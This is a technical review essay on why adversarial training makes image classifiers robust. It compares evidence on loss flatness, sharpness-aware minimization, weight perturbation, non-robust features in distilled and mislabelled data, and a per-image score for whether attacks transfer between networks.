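Gradients are related in a similar way. If $g$ is the gradient of one image's loss with respect to the first layer's output, the weight gradient is $gx^\top$ and the input gradient is $W^\top g$. With $\|W\|$ as the largest factor by which $W$ stretches any vector,

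$$\|\nabla_x L\|_2 \le \frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|_2}\,\|\nabla_W L\|_F.$$

A small weight gradient on every image would therefore limit the input gradients. But training drives only the average weight gradient towards zero, and large gradients from different images can cancel out.

### Sharper with larger budgets, flatter with better robustness

Measurements of flatness in trained networks seem to conflict. In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with perturbation budgets of 0, 2, 4 and 8/255. For each network, they estimated the 20 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian of its own training loss with respect to the weights. The eigenvalues rose consistently with the budget, so larger budgets led to sharper minima.

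They attribute this partly to sudden changes in the worst perturbation as the weights move. In their one-weight example, the input is 1 and the loss is $\log(1+e^{\theta x})$. An attacker who can move the input by ε raises it when θ is positive and lowers it when θ is negative, so the attacked loss is

$$\log\left(1+e^{\theta+\epsilon|\theta|}\right).$$

The slope jumps from $(1-\epsilon)/2$ to $(1+\epsilon)/2$ at θ = 0. It goes from 0.2 to 0.8 when ε = 0.6, and from −0.1 to 1.1 when ε = 1.2. Because the slope changes sign in the second case, the minimum is at θ = 0, where the classifier's output does not depend on its input.

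*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, by Stutz, Hein and Schiele, found that flatter minima are associated with better robustness on new images. They compared adversarial training recipes on CIFAR-10, nearly all with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and measured how much the loss on attacked test images rose when they changed the weights. For random changes of up to half the length of each layer's weight vector, the rise had a correlation of 0.85 with the loss before the change. For worst-case changes of up to 0.075% of that length, the correlation was 0.54.

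Both findings can hold because the comparisons differ. Changing the budget changes the loss function, and a harder loss can have sharper minima even when it produces a more robust network. Of Liu and colleagues' four networks, the one trained with a budget of zero had the flattest minimum, but this is ordinary training, which gives no robustness at 8/255. Stutz and colleagues compared minima of essentially one loss. The directions measured also differ. The largest eigenvalues describe the sharpest directions, while the stronger correlation is for random directions. When Liu and colleagues moved the weights in a random direction, the robust error did not change.

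Liu and colleagues' eigenvalues also depend on the scale of the weights, which they did not correct for. Stutz and colleagues rescaled one network in two ways without affecting its robustness, and its largest eigenvalue changed from 1,990 to 505 with one rescaling and to 7,936 with the other. *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025) adds that Hessian measures generally hold the adversarial examples fixed, which excludes sudden changes in the worst perturbation. I therefore trust the direction of Liu and colleagues' trend more than its size.

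The correlation that Stutz and colleagues found seems to come largely from robust overfitting, the late stage of training when robust accuracy falls on test images but still rises on training images. They sorted their training recipes into three groups by robust accuracy at the end of training. The best group averaged 45.7% under AutoAttack and the worst 39.0%, and random weight changes raised the worst group's loss under attack three times as much as the best group's. When they stopped each run at its best epoch, the averages were 46.4% and 45.6%, so most of the difference between the groups had come from the last part of training. Stopping early also gave flatter minima, so flatness may still matter. However, the flattest of the listed networks, trained with Entropy-SGD, which seeks flat minima, had only 41.4% robust accuracy.

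All this concerns the loss on attacked images. For the loss on unaltered images, Kim and colleagues found that flatness correlated weakly with lower robustness.

### Perturbing the weights during training

Sharpness-aware minimization imposes flatness directly. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced it to raise ordinary accuracy. Their objective, apart from a penalty on large weights, is

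$$\min_w\;\max_{\|v\|_2\le\rho} L(w+v),$$

where $L$ is the loss on unaltered images and ρ is the largest permitted weight change. Each update has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the batch's loss at the current weights.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ along that gradient, which raises the loss.
3. Compute a second gradient at this new point.
4. Return to the original weights and take an ordinary training step with the second gradient.

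To first order, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is the same as ordinary training on $L + \rho\|\nabla_w L\|_2$. When the perturbation budget is small, adversarial training adds a similar penalty, but on the gradient with respect to the input. SAM needs two gradients per update instead of one. It reduced the CIFAR-10 test error of one WideResNet from 2.2% to 1.6%.

In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang perturbed both the images and the weights. Their method, AWP, first runs ten steps of PGD on the images. It then moves the weights one step in the direction that most raises the loss on the attacked batch, capping the change in each layer at 0.5% to 1% of the norm of that layer's weights. It computes the gradient at the perturbed weights, then restores the original weights and applies the update to them. The extra step adds about 8% to the training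 time.

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, AWP raised robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD from 44.44% to 54.73% at the end of training. At the best epoch, the gain was smaller, from 52.79% to 55.39%. Early stopping without AWP would have recovered more than eight of the ten points gained at the end of training. On a WideResNet, AWP raised the best accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.60% to 54.04%.

A network can have a flatter loss and still be less robust. Wu and colleagues got their flattest loss and smallest generalisation gap when they allowed weight changes of 2%, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images. Random weight changes hardly affected flatness or robustness until they were very large, when they made the network hard to train.

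In *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) conclude that AWP helps mainly by suppressing robust overfitting. They perturbed the weights to raise the loss only on selected attacked images. Selecting images with a low loss, which the network already fitted well, was enough to stop the overfitting, while selecting images with a high loss did not stop it and lowered robustness. Their resulting method raised a WideResNet's accuracy under twenty-step PGD from AWP's 58.57% to 62.87%, but only from 55.78% to 56.62% under an attack that uses differences between logits. Most of the apparent gain was therefore specific to PGD on the cross-entropy loss.

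AWP is decent evidence that flatness helps an adversarially trained network stay robust on new images. It can't show that flatness produces robustness in the first place, because every update still uses attacked images.

### How much robustness SAM gives by itself

SAM uses no attacked images, so it is a cleaner test. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18s with ρ between 0.1 and 0.5, well above the default of 0.05 that Foret and colleagues recommend. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 32/255. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual optimiser for these networks.

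| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 93.9% | 13.9% | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| SGD | 94.5% | 31.7% | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.4% | 43.6% | 77.7% | 19.6% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 51.8% | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 84.5% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 52.4% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 128/255 | 89.2% | 84.8% | 64.2% | 57.5% |

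SAM raises robust accuracy without lowering ordinary accuracy, whereas adversarial training lowers it. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that SAM raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 3.4% to 25.4%, but the 3.4% is for training with Adam. With SGD, the starting figure is 11.4%. With ρ = 0.4, SAM closes 38% of the gap between SGD and ℓ2 adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and 30% on CIFAR-100. With ρ = 0.5, accuracy under AutoAttack is 58.4% on CIFAR-10 and 30.1% on CIFAR-100, which closes about 50% and 41% of the gap, respectively.

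The budget is also tiny, enough to change each pixel value by only about half a level out of 255 if spread evenly over an image. In the workshop paper that first proposed SAM as a substitute for adversarial training, Wei and colleagues also tested ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-100. When each value could change by one level, SAM raised accuracy from 13.6% to 28.3%. At two levels, it raised accuracy from 1.7% to 6.5%, while a network adversarially trained at that budget had 50.6% accuracy. At the usual eight levels, SAM would presumably give almost no protection.

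Mild adversarial training is a strong alternative to SAM even where ordinary accuracy matters most. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 with an ℓ2 budget of only 16/255. Its accuracy was 74.3% on unaltered images, 2.2 points below SGD, and 57.9% under the AutoAttack test in the table. The best SAM network reached only 30.1% on that test, though adversarial training requires several times as much computation. SAM's benefit also varies with the architecture. On a WideResNet for CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 39.6% to 42.0%.

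Zhang and colleagues think SAM works by favouring robust features. They base this on the single-layer comparison and their proof about a linear model, in which SAM has a small effect. By their formula, SAM would need a perturbation of 1.22 to double the relative weight on the strong feature, but the formula holds only for small perturbations.

Their accuracy tests don't measure which features the networks use. SAM could also have lowered the input gradients, as the first-layer inequality would allow, or widened the margins in some other way. Finding out which kinds of attack SAM protects against would test the feature explanation more directly.

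### Confident mistakes with low curvature

To support their claim that flatness protects a network only close to an image, Walter and colleagues apply the single-layer algebra at the other end of the network. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features entering the last layer, $w$ that layer's weights, and $p_j$ the predicted probability of class $j$. A change in the features is then equivalent to a change in $w$. They measure flatness with respect to $w$ by the relative sharpness

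$$\kappa = \|w\|_F^2\;\|\phi(x)\|_2^2\,\sum_j p_j(1-p_j).$$

The sum depends only on how confident the prediction is. With two classes, it is 0.18 when the network gives one of them a probability of 0.9, and 0.002 when that probability is 0.999. The formula doesn't include the correct label, so the sum can be as low for a confident mistake as for a confident correct answer.

Walter and colleagues followed ten-step PGD attacks on an ordinary ResNet-18 at 8/255. Relative sharpness rose to a peak as the attack approached the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero beyond it, while the loss stayed high. They call this region beyond the boundary the "Uncanny Valley".

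"Flat" has a narrower meaning here than in SAM, because relative sharpness measures curvature and ignores slope. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Its length is close to zero for a confident correct answer but about 1.4 for a confident mistake. In the Uncanny Valley, the loss on the correct label is therefore nearly linear in the last layer's weights, but steep. SAM's measure, the largest rise in loss within a given distance, could be large there.

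### The missing first-order term

Walter and colleagues also derived a guarantee from relative sharpness. If the features change by at most $L$ per unit of input distance and always have a length of at least $r$, they claim that moving an image by δ raises its loss by at most

$$\frac{\delta^2L^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa + \frac{\delta^3L^6}{24r^3}\,km,$$

where $k$ and $m$ are the dimensions of the last layer's weight matrix. The bound has no term proportional to δ. They dropped that term because the gradient is zero at a minimum of the training loss.

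Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, points out that only the average gradient has to be zero there. His counterexample has three training examples, all with the input $x = 1$, two labeled 1 and one labeled 0. The classifier has one weight per class and no hidden layers, so the input is its own feature. The average loss is lowest when class 1 has a probability of 2/3, which happens when the weights are 0 for class 0 and $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ for class 1. The slope of the loss with respect to the weight for class 1 is −1/3 on each example labeled 1 and +2/3 on the example labeled 0. The slopes add up to zero, but none of them is zero.

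Now move one of the inputs with label 1 from 1 to 0.99. Its loss rises by

$$\log\left(1+2^{-0.99}\right)-\log\left(1+2^{-1}\right)\approx 0.00232.$$

In the bound, the squared weights add up to 0.480 and the sum over probabilities is 4/9, so κ is 0.2135. With δ = 0.01, $r$ = 0.99, $L$ = 1, $k$ = 2 and $m$ = 1, the quadratic term is 0.0000109 and the cubic term is 0.0000001, for a total of 0.0000110. The true increase is more than 210 times as large. The slope of the loss with respect to the input has size 0.231, so the first-order term missing from the bound is 0.231 × 0.01 = 0.00231, which is nearly all of the true increase.

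The counterexample violates the formula's guarantee about the loss, but it is not an adversarial example in the usual sense because the prediction doesn't change. The formula guarantees that moving the input by up to 0.0299 will raise the loss by at most 0.0001. The counterexample moves the input by a third of that distance and raises the loss by 23 times the allowed amount.

A network that fits its training data well has much smaller slopes on individual training images, so Opazo also tested five trained CIFAR-10 ResNets on 2,048 test images. He moved the last-layer features along the gradient by up to 0.3% of their length, and the loss always rose by more than the quadratic term. At a tolerance of 0.1, the radius computed from that term alone let the loss rise too much in 24% of cases. These tests show that the missing slope matters in real networks, but they don't measure how often the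 full bound fails, because they moved features instead of pixels and left out the cubic term.

Opazo's corrected bound restores it. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, $d$ the change in the features, and $D$ the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes, the loss rises by at most

$$\|g\|_2\|d\|_2 + \tfrac{1}{8}D^2\|d\|_2^2.$$

In the counterexample, this gives 0.0023165, while the true increase is 0.0023158. The corrected bound no longer contains κ. Its leading term is a slope with respect to the features, which is closer to input smoothness than to flatness in the weights.

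He also found that adding the same vector to every class's weights changes no prediction but can make the value the formula gives for κ arbitrarily large, which is a separate defect. Even setting one class's weights to zero, a standard convention, doubles the value on average compared with centring the weights on zero.

The missing term invalidates Walter and colleagues' certificate and their proof that flatness over a training set guarantees even local robustness. Their bound for a single image can't replace that proof, because it assumes a minimum of that image's own loss, and cross-entropy has no such minimum at finite weights unless the features are all zero. Flatness and robustness are still connected, though more weakly, when a prediction is confident and correct, because the slope and the curvature are then both small. This may be why Walter and colleagues found that the loss stayed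 low over a longer stretch of the attack when the relative sharpness at the unaltered image was low.

The Uncanny Valley observation doesn't depend on the certificate. The second defect doesn't affect it either, because the weights stay fixed during an attack, so the defect could change only the scale of the curve.

Another of Walter and colleagues' experiments also holds up, and it counts most heavily against flatness as the source of robustness. They multiplied the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50, without retraining. Ignoring bias terms, this multiplies every logit by the same factor and doesn't change the predictions. With a factor of 50, the loss stayed almost constant along most of an attack's path and then rose sharply, whereas with a factor of 0.5 it rose from the first step. The decision boundary had not moved, so the attacker needed the same perturbation to change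 the prediction. Rescaling can therefore make a network almost perfectly flat around its test images, by this measure, without removing any of its adversarial examples.

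## Training on altered data

Changing the training images is the most direct test of feature suppression, whereas penalties and weight perturbations change how a network learns from those images. If adversarial training makes networks robust by suppressing non-robust features, then ordinary training should also produce a robust network when no non-robust feature in the training images predicts the label.

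Removing the features is hard because nobody can point to them in a photograph. Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to remove them.

### A data set distilled from a robust network

They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The last layer of this network computes its prediction entirely from the activations of the layer before it, written $g(x)$, so they treated these activations as the features that the network uses. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, they then did the following:

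1. Pick another training image at random, whatever its class, as a starting point.
2. Adjust its pixels by gradient descent for 1,000 steps, to bring the robust network's activations as close as possible to those for $x$.
3. Add the result, $x_r$, to a new training set with the label $y$.

In symbols, the second step solves

$$\min_{x_r}\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2.$$

The features that the robust network uses should have nearly the same values in $x_r$ as in $x$, so they still predict the label. The other features should keep their values from the starting image, whose class was random, so they should carry no information about $y$. This second claim is an assumption, because gradient descent changes pixels and may alter those features too.

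Ilyas and colleagues then trained networks in the ordinary way on the new images and tested them on the original test images. As a control, they built a second data set the same way, but with an ordinary network instead of the robust one. The table gives accuracy under PGD at two ℓ2 budgets.

| Training | Unaltered images | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
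| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images distilled from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images distilled from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| The same, starting from noise instead of photographs | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |

The control shows that robustness depended on which network supplied the features, and that synthetic images alone weren't enough to produce it. The results were the same when the new network had a different architecture from the old one, so the images don't simply encode the old network's weights.

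However, training on the distilled images recovers only part of the robustness that adversarial training gains over ordinary training, 56% at a budget of 0.25 and 31% at 0.5. Some of the shortfall is due to overfitting. At 0.25, the network trained on images distilled from noise had 77.33% robust accuracy on its training images and 62.49% on test images distilled in the same way. Its robust accuracy was lower still on the original test images, at 48.27%, because distilled images differ from real photographs.

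The method also still needs adversarial training to produce the network that supplies the features. The result shows that a data set can pass on some of that network's robustness, and it fits the idea that the robust network uses different features. How strongly it supports the claim that removing features caused the robustness depends on how well the procedure removed them.

### Learning from the wrong labels

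Ilyas and colleagues also built data sets in which only non-robust features should help a network classify new images. They took an image of class $y$, chose a target class $t$, ran 100 steps of PGD to make an ordinary network predict $t$, and labelled the perturbed image $t$. The perturbation had an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5, so a picture of a dog still looked like a dog but might be labelled "cat". They chose $t$ at random in one version and used the class after $y$ on the list in the other.

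An example adapted from Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues' *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) shows why they needed both random and swapped labels. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, the labels are scored the same way, and the attack can shift the feature by 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature is unrelated to them at first, but each attack moves it 0.1 towards the assigned label. The average product of feature and label is then 0.1, so a network could learn a little from this robust feature. If the labels are swapped, the attack only lowers the feature to 0.9 for a cat labelled "dog", and the average product is −0.9. A network that learned from the feature would then get real cats and dogs wrong.

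Networks trained on these mislabelled images classified 63.3% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly when the labels were random, and 43.7% when each label was shifted to the next class. On a subset of ImageNet with nine groups of animals, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. Guessing would give about 10%. The CIFAR-10 network trained on shifted labels agreed with those labels on only 16.2% of test images, so it had learned more from the invisible perturbations than from the visible objects. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations against a robust network instead, accuracy on the true labels fell to 5.8%, and agreement with the shifted labels rose to 65.5%.

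Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much a network could learn from robust features that the attack had slightly shifted. Goh trained a linear classifier on only ten provably robust linear features. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on real CIFAR-10 images after training on random labels, but only 6.81% after training on shifted labels. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which matches the ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so robust features may account for a larger share than Goh's comparison suggests. The shifted-label result does not have this problem, so it is the better evidence.

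Eric Wallace raised a different objection, that the new network merely distils the old one by learning from its predictions. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the new network can't be copying the old one's weights, since the effect appears even when the two have different architectures. They said their explanation already proposes that it copies the old one's features. The new network can classify real photographs only if those features predict the photographs' classes.

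The mislabelled data sets therefore show that PGD perturbations against ordinary networks contain patterns that help classify real images. The feature suppression explanation requires such patterns, but their existence doesn't show that adversarial training works by suppressing them.

### How useful the non-robust features are

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, dispute that these patterns are truly useful. They compare the patterns to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone plants in training images to trigger a certain prediction. They argue that a truly useful feature should also help when a network learns without labels.

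To test this, Li and colleagues distilled robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and trained networks on each by four methods. One was ordinary supervised training, and the other three were self-supervised methods, which learn by matching altered copies of an image, filling in hidden patches or removing noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with the original images. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust data and 0.307 for the non-robust data.

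The low ratio is weaker evidence against Ilyas and colleagues' account than it appears. Each image in the non-robust set is a random photograph, changed by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 length, with a label that matches only the change. A self-supervised network trains without labels, so its training does little to favor representing a faint pattern over the visible photograph. It would probably fail to represent the pattern even if the pattern predicted the label perfectly. The comparison with a backdoor is also imperfect, because the non-robust features still predict the class in the original test photographs, where nobody planted them. Adversarial training of a classifier uses labels, so explaining it depends on how useful features are when labels are available.

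Li and colleagues show that the patterns depend on the training method. Adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures but poorly between supervised and self-supervised networks, even when both were ResNet-50s.

Useful non-robust features also occur in medical images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the mislabelling experiment on five medical image datasets, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and random target classes. Training on the set built from non-robust features gave a balanced accuracy (which weights every class equally) of 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on two-class chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. Leakage of the kind Goh found may contribute to the tissue-slide result. It can't explain the X-ray result if the target always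 differed from the true class, because with two classes every label would then be swapped.

Mouton and colleagues also adversarially trained a network on each data set to estimate how much accuracy depends on non-robust features. Balanced accuracy fell from 88.55% to 76.08% on the tissue slides and from 82.90% to 72.60% on retinal scans. The loss across the five sets ranged from 2 to 12 points. Networks that learned from non-robust features alone did far better than guessing, so much of the information in those features must duplicate what robust features provide. The loss may overstate what non-robust features contribute, because adversarial training can lower accuracy in other ways, such as by making the data harder to fit.

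Ordinary networks did much worse once the images were blurred, noisy or compressed. On retinal scans damaged in these ways, the ordinary network scored 27.72% and the adversarially trained one 60.90%. Chest X-rays were the only exception. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the adversarially trained networks kept between 57% and 74% accuracy, while the others kept almost none.

### Adversarial examples without useful features

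PGD moves an image towards the target class, so it tends to pick up patterns that belong to that class. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that avoid this. The attack fools one network $f$ while ten other networks $f_i$, trained on the same data from different random starts, continue to recognise the original class. It minimises

$$L(f,x,t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i,x,y).$$

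A pattern that predicts the target class in general would also push the ten other networks toward that class, so the second term discourages it and leaves perturbations specific to $f$. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, these perturbations fooled $f$ in 98.6% of cases, almost as often as PGD (99.6%). They made a newly trained network predict the target class in only 0.8% of cases, compared with 52.1% for PGD.

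A new network also learned nothing useful from these perturbations. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with shifted labels, the new network classified 2.5% of real test images correctly and gave the shifted label for 75.9%. With PGD perturbations, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%. So even with PGD, this network relied more on visible objects than on non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues had found the opposite with a smaller ℓ2 budget. The kind of feature a network relies on more seems to depend on the details of the attack.

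In another example, the data contain no fragile feature. The images are all black or all white, with pixel values of −1 or +1 plus small random noise, and 10% of them have the wrong label. A classifier that uses average brightness withstands any change of less than 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images. The network was robust after one pass through the data, but after it had fitted 99.9% of the images, wrong labels included, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to reverse its prediction on almost every test image. Fitting the wrong labels had forced its output to change sharply over short distances.

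Engstrom and colleagues accept both findings but argue that useful features still cause some adversarial examples, so fixing a network's "bugs" would not eliminate them all. They add that Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer between networks, and that training on them does not help a network classify unaltered images. This supports their view that transfer comes from features the networks share.

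That reply is a good defence of their claim about why adversarial examples exist, but a weaker defence of feature suppression as an explanation of adversarial training. Nakkiran's perturbations stay within the same budget as the others, so a network that is robust at that budget must resist both kinds. Adversarial training must therefore also protect against perturbations that exploit no useful feature, and it is not obvious how cleaning the data would do this.

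### Robustness from data under stronger attacks

Ilyas and colleagues tested their distilled data carefully by the standards of 2019. They ran PGD for up to 2,500 steps and tried another loss, and accuracy levelled off at 48.27% at a budget of 0.25. AutoAttack did not yet exist, but Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, later applied it to networks trained on CIFAR-10 images they had distilled from an ℓ∞-robust ResNet-50. The table gives their results at 8/255, with adversarially trained networks of the same architectures for comparison.

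| Network | Distilled data, unaltered images | Distilled data, PGD | Distilled data, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 59.15% | 52.91% | 0.00% | 26.18% |
| AlexNet | 51.62% | 25.64% | 0.02% | 18.95% |
| VGG11 | 61.59% | 34.64% | 0.40% | 24.09% |
| ResNet20 | 66.29% | 7.35% | 0.00% | 35.35% |

Nearly all the apparent robustness came from gradient masking. The small convolutional network kept 52.18% accuracy under AutoAttack's version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, but less than 0.1% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Tsilivis and colleagues found that the networks were extremely confident on nearly every test image, which made the loss gradient vanish on the images they classified correctly. The loss and its gradient kept growing during training on misclassified images, whereas adversarial training lowered the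 loss on both kinds of image.

Tsilivis and colleagues also tried to design better training data. They used kernel regression, a method whose predictions are an explicit formula in the training images and labels, with a kernel that describes infinitely wide neural networks. With this formula, an algorithm can attack a batch of images and then adjust the training data to reduce the loss on the attacked images. The small convolutional network trained on the resulting CIFAR-10 data reached 67.03% accuracy under PGD, more than double the 31.49% from adversarial training. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.00%. The objective probably explains much of this failure, because the algorithm optimized the data against a gradient attack, and the gradients shrank as it ran.

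The training recipe may have made these results worse. Tsilivis and colleagues trained for up to 2,000 epochs without data augmentation (random changes such as flips and crops), which makes it easy for a network to memorise its images. They also chose the learning rate by accuracy under PGD attack, which favours networks that mask gradients. Li and colleagues varied the augmentation for a ResNet-18 trained on data distilled from an ℓ2-robust network. Under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, it had 8.24% accuracy without augmentation and 19.49% with flips and crops. The second figure is close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had measured with PGD, so their ℓ2 result largely holds under the stronger attack. But 19.49% is still far below the 70.90% of Ilyas and colleagues' adversarially trained network.

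Little accuracy remains under ℓ∞ attacks. Li and colleagues measured 3.52% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 after supervised training on data distilled from an ℓ∞-robust network. The self-supervised networks scored lower, with 2.73% for the method that fills in hidden patches and 0.23% for the one that matches altered copies of the same image.

### Incomplete mechanism or incomplete cleaning

Non-robust features do predict labels, but training on distilled data does not make a network as robust as adversarial training does. One reading is that suppressing these features is only part of how adversarial training works. Nakkiran's examples support this reading because they show that a network can be fragile in ways that don't depend on any useful pattern in the data. In distilled data, a non-robust feature is at best uninformative, so the network gains nothing by using it but may still respond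 to it by accident. Adversarial training, by contrast, repeatedly presents the harmful change with the correct label, and each weight update reduces the damage.

Alternatively, suppression may be the right explanation, but distillation fails to remove the fragile features. The robust network used for distillation misclassified 29% of attacked images at its training budget, so some of its own features were presumably fragile. The starting photographs may also leave traces of fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues got more robustness at a budget of 0.5 when they started from noise (29.40%) than from photographs (21.85%), although they also ran the optimisation from noise ten times as long.

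Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) propose in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many non-robust features are small parts of robust ones, which might make it impossible to remove the non-robust features completely. For example, the texture of a dog's nose is easy to disturb, but it is part of the shape of the whole dog, which is hard to disturb. Removing the texture without damaging the shape would then be difficult.

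They tested this by training networks on mislabelled images and testing them on images distilled from a robust network. If the two kinds of feature were separate, and the distillation had worked, a network that had learned only non-robust features should do no better than guessing. With random labels, the CIFAR-10 network scored 21% to 24% on test images from robust networks with various budgets. With permuted labels, which rule out Goh's leakage, it scored only 11% to 14%, barely above the 10% from guessing. The evidence was stronger on nine ImageNet classes, where the network trained on permuted labels scored 22% to 24% and guessing would give 11%.

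Springer and colleagues take this as evidence of entanglement, but the same scores would appear if distillation had left some separate non-robust features in the images. Either way, the supposedly clean images still contain patterns that a network trained on non-robust features can use, so the failure of distilled data cannot refute feature suppression.

The two readings make different predictions about the attacks that still succeed against a network trained on distilled data. If non-robust features survived the distillation, those attacks should exploit them, and a new network trained on the perturbed images, with the target classes as labels, should learn to classify real photographs. If the weakness lies in the network instead, the perturbations should be like Nakkiran's, and the new network should learn nothing from them.

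## Sorting successful attacks into two kinds

An attack can fool a network by changing a pattern that predicts labels in real images or by exploiting a quirk of that network's weights. Training a new network on the attacked images shows which kind is more common, but only for a whole set of attacks. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) devised a measure that sorts attacks one image at a time. They applied it to ordinary training, SAM, adversarial training and training on distilled data, so they could compare feature suppression and sharpness within one experimental design.

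### Scoring an attack with four other networks

Crawford and colleagues attacked one network, then fed the original image and its attacked copy to four others trained in the same way from different random seeds. Such networks usually end up with similar decision boundaries, so they probably rely on similar features. If the attack changed one of those features, the outputs of the other four networks should change too. If their outputs stay the same, the attack probably found a flaw in the first network alone, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug. Ilyas and colleagues had already argued that attacks transfer between networks because the networks learn similar non-robust features.

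Let $\bar f$ be the average of the four networks' predicted probabilities, $x$ an image of class $y$, and $x'$ the attacked copy, which the first network assigns to class $y'$. The score is

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\left(\bar f(x),\,\bar f(x')\right)}{D(y,y')}.$$

The numerator is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two sets of probabilities. It is the square root of the mean Kullback–Leibler divergence of the two sets from their average. The distance is zero when the sets are identical and largest when they have no class in common. The denominator $D(y,y')$ is the average distance between the outputs for two unaltered images, one from each class. Dividing by it corrects for confidence, because confident networks produce larger distances. A score of 1 means that the attack changed the four networks' average output as much as replacing the image with a real one from the other class would.

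Crawford and colleagues mostly report the share of successful attacks that score below 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10, which are strict limits. Suppose the four networks give the correct class an average probability of 99% on unaltered images, and the rest goes to the attacker's class. The score then stays below 0.05 only if the attack leaves the correct class with at least about 97.5%. If the probability drops to 90%, the score is 0.19, even though the average prediction is still correct. A score of 0.35 could mean that the attack completely fooled one of the four networks or lowered the confidence of all four to about 75%. So a score below 0.05 is good evidence that the attack hardly affects the other networks, but a higher score doesn't show that it fools them.

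### Two checks on the measure

Crawford and colleagues first tested whether a new network can learn from attacks that change the other networks' outputs. They repeated the experiment with mislabelled images, and accuracy on real test images was 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones. When they instead made the perturbations with Nakkiran's method, which fools one network while keeping others correct, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, about what guessing would give.

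The other check used random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes. Since the networks had trained on images altered in these ways, they should have learned features that survive the alterations. When Crawford and colleagues applied them to images attacked with ordinary PGD at 16/255, the networks still assigned 95.1% of the images to the attacker's class. With Nakkiran's method, only 3.9% stayed in the attacker's class, and 85.7% went back to the correct one.

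Both checks compare ordinary attacks with attacks built to score low, so they don't test the low-scoring attacks that PGD finds by itself or attacks with intermediate scores. The second result may also have another cause. An attack that has to keep several other networks correct has less freedom, so it may end closer to the decision boundary of the network it fools, where almost any alteration could undo it.

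### Weak and strong attacks

Crawford and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 and attacked the test images with 100 steps of PGD, aiming at a particular wrong class. They scored only the attacks that succeeded. The last two columns of the table show rough shares of all test images, calculated by multiplying the shares of successful attacks by the model's failure rate.

| Training | Budget (ℓ∞) | Robust accuracy | Successes scoring below 0.05 | All test images: attack scores below 0.05 | All test images: attack scores higher |
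|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 51.4% | 17% | 16% |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 32.3% | 31% | 65% |
| Ordinary | 5/255 | 0.7% | 10.4% | 10% | 89% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99% |
| SAM | 1/255 | 79.1% | 9.2% | 2% | 19% |
| SAM | 3/255 | 7.5% | 8.0% | 7% | 85% |
| SAM | 5/255 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 2% | 98% |
| Adversarial | 5/255 | 78.8% | 29.8% | 6% | 15% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 26.1% | 10% | 28% |
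| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2% | 18.1% | 16% | 70% |
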